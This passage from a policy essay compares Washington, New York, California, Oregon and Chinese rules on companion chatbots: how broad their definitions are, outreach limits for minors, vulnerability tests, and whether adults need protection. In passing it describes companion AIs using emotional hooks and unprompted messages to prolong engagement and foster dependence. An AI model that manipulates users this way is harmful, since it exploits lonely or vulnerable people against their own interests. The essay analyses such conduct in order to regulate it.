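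The definitions also worry companies that don't think of their products as companions. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a business using a chatbot to build brand loyalty or engagement could fall into the regulated category. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* agrees that the laws may cover systems that weren't designed or labelled as companions. This breadth may be justified, because people do use general-purpose assistants as companions, and a product's label doesn't help a teenager in distress.

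Some vagueness may also be useful. If Washington banned only a fixed list of phrases, companies could get around the ban with an unlisted one such as "There's something I meant to tell you", the kind of hint that kept people longest in the farewell experiments. Because the law introduces its eight examples with "including", a court can apply it to techniques that aren't listed.

A precise rule seems possible for outreach, though. A law could forbid unprompted emotional messages to known minors unless the minor and a guardian have asked for them, with an exception for crisis referrals. An auditor could check compliance from the settings and the message log, without deciding whether any particular message was manipulative.

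The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) make similar complaints about their country's rules in *Precision Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. They find the definitions unclear and the test of who is vulnerable too simple, and propose adding people's mental state to that test. This would help severely depressed adults, whom age-based rules overlook, but companies would have to learn who is severely depressed. Letting users request protection would avoid much of that intrusion, but would miss people who don't ask.

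### Should the rules protect adults?

Just Security objects that US law has no dedicated statute against making adults emotionally dependent on a companion. Adults are vulnerable too, and the article cites a national survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year. In Washington, companies can lawfully send a lonely 70-year-old every kind of prompt to return that the state wants them to keep from a 17-year-old. General consumer law still forbids companies from deceiving adults, but a message can encourage dependence without being false.

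One view is that adults should decide for themselves what relationships they have. *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) compares the laws of New York and California with China's draft and finds that the American approach assumes this, with the law intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. In Xin's account, the Chinese approach instead treats users as vulnerable and relies on the state to protect them. The American position has merit because a regulator can't easily distinguish dependence from a comfort that somebody has sensibly chosen. Limits on what a companion may say can also raise free-speech problems, which Gluck notes even for Oregon's rules on minors.

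None of the three state laws expressly requires a companion AI to stop messaging an adult who tells it to stop, though respecting adults' choices means honoring that request. Legislators could add this duty without defining dependence, requiring companies to monitor users' moods or banning any kind of relationship. Companies would only have to record the request and obey it.
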